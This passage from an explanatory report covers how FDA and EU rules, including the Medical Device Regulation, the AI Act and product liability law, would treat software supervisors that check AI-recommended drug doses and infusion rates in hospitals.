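The same criteria apply to the supervisor, and the FDA assesses each function of a product separately. In the table, the rows on interactions, digoxin and sepsis come from the FDA's examples. The other rows apply the FDA's reasoning to cases it does not discuss.

| What the supervisor does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor about a drug interaction or allergy | Exempt | The FDA lists it as an example |
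| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Exempt | The FDA lists it as an example |
| Warns that a patient's kidneys are too weak for the enoxaparin dose, and shows the label | Probably exempt | It resembles the digoxin example, and the doctor has time to check |
| Blocks the enoxaparin order with a hard limit | Probably a device | It overrules the doctor's judgement |
| Detects possible sepsis and alerts staff | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision |
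| Checks noradrenaline rates against a continuous blood pressure trace | Device | It analyses a pattern, and the decision is urgent |

Even exempt functions must give the doctor an explanation of their output. The FDA recommends that software describe its method and validation in plain language, identify the data it used, and flag missing or unexpected values. Two lines are enough for a kidney rule, but a language model that judges a whole care plan would be much harder to explain, because its maker may not be able to say why it rated one plan above another.

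This boundary gives a company that wants to avoid FDA review a reason to sell a supervisor that only warns, even for errors that would justify a block. Clinicians overrode more than 90% of the soft-limit alerts in the infusion pump data described earlier, so a supervisor that only warns could protect patients less than one that blocks.

### Devices that adjust treatment automatically

Software that changes a pump rate on its own is well outside the exemption. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a physiological variable and adjust treatment in response, including systems that control blood pressure with drugs. FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing such controllers, or an equivalent method.

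Several of the recommendations resemble parts of a supervisor. Manufacturers should consider limits on the dose, how quickly it changes, and the total delivered, including any drug that has not yet taken effect. The propofol envelope described earlier also depends on this last quantity. The device should also detect unsafe conditions and switch to a fallback mode. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate and show staff why it switched, how much drug the patient has received, and how to fix the problem.

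The manufacturer then has to show that staff can take over in time. The FDA recommends testing the device under the worst foreseeable conditions, with noisy sensors, failed pumps and sudden changes in the patient's other treatments. It also recommends logging every mode change and staff intervention in enough detail to trace the cause of an injury.

In its guidance, the FDA warns that a controller can keep a measurement normal while the patient gets worse. If a patient is bleeding slowly, the controller may keep raising the noradrenaline rate, so the blood pressure stays steady and the monitor's alarm never sounds. Staff adjusting the pump by hand would have noticed that the patient needed more and more of the drug. The FDA therefore recommends showing staff the current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary. A supervisor that checks only whether each new rate is safe could miss the same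 trend.

The guidance mentions supervisory layers that decide when a device should change modes, but only as one possible design. It does not call for an independent program to check every dose. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning beyond asking manufacturers to describe the model and its training and to discuss the design with the agency. TechTarget reports that the FDA was still collecting views on generative AI devices in autumn 2026, having published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October.

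### European rules

A drug-checking supervisor is more likely to be a medical device in the European Union than in the United States. In Snitem and Philips France (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Philips program for intensive care and anaesthesia. It compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor planned to prescribe and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court ruled that software with such a function is a medical device even if it does not act directly on the body. The kidney rule does much the same, so it would almost certainly be a device in the EU, although the FDA would probably exempt it as a warning.

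The court applied an older law, which the Medical Device Regulation has since replaced. The regulation sorts devices by risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). A supervisor for noradrenaline could well be in class III, where the regulation also puts closed-loop systems. An independent organisation has to assess any device in class IIa or above before the manufacturer can sell it. Hospitals that build a supervisor for their own use can avoid some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

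The EU's AI Act classifies AI in devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk and imposes additional duties. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

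These duties concern human oversight, so a hospital could not meet them with a supervisor alone. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but leaves the choice to the developer. Neither the AI Act nor the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent program to check each recommendation before it takes effect. The two FDA guidance documents don't either, and the FDA's account of IEC 60601-1-10 doesn't suggest that the standard does.

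The AI Act may not apply to every supervisor. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple kidney check would come under device law alone. A supervisor that uses a language model to judge care plans would come under both laws.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for devices could change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

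### Who answers for a missed error

If a supervisor passes the double dose of enoxaparin and the woman bleeds, several parties could share the blame. The developer's agent recommended the dose, and the vendor's supervisor failed to stop it. A hospital committee may have let the software accept a creatinine result that was too old, and a doctor signed the order. The law does not yet have a general rule for dividing responsibility among them.

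*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, in which organisations do not always settle who is responsible for choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting a system, or do not carry out those responsibilities consistently. Agyei proposes assigning these duties for the whole life of the product and setting up procedures for investigating incidents, informing patients and giving them redress. The paper does not claim that clinical AI is outside the law, or that the law already imposes each of these duties.

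A revised EU directive makes manufacturers' liability clearer by treating software as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. But the patient still has to show that the supervisor was defective, and one missed error may not be enough. For example, if the vendor had stated clearly that the supervisor did not check kidney function, a court might find that it worked as described and consider instead whether the hospital was liable for relying on it.
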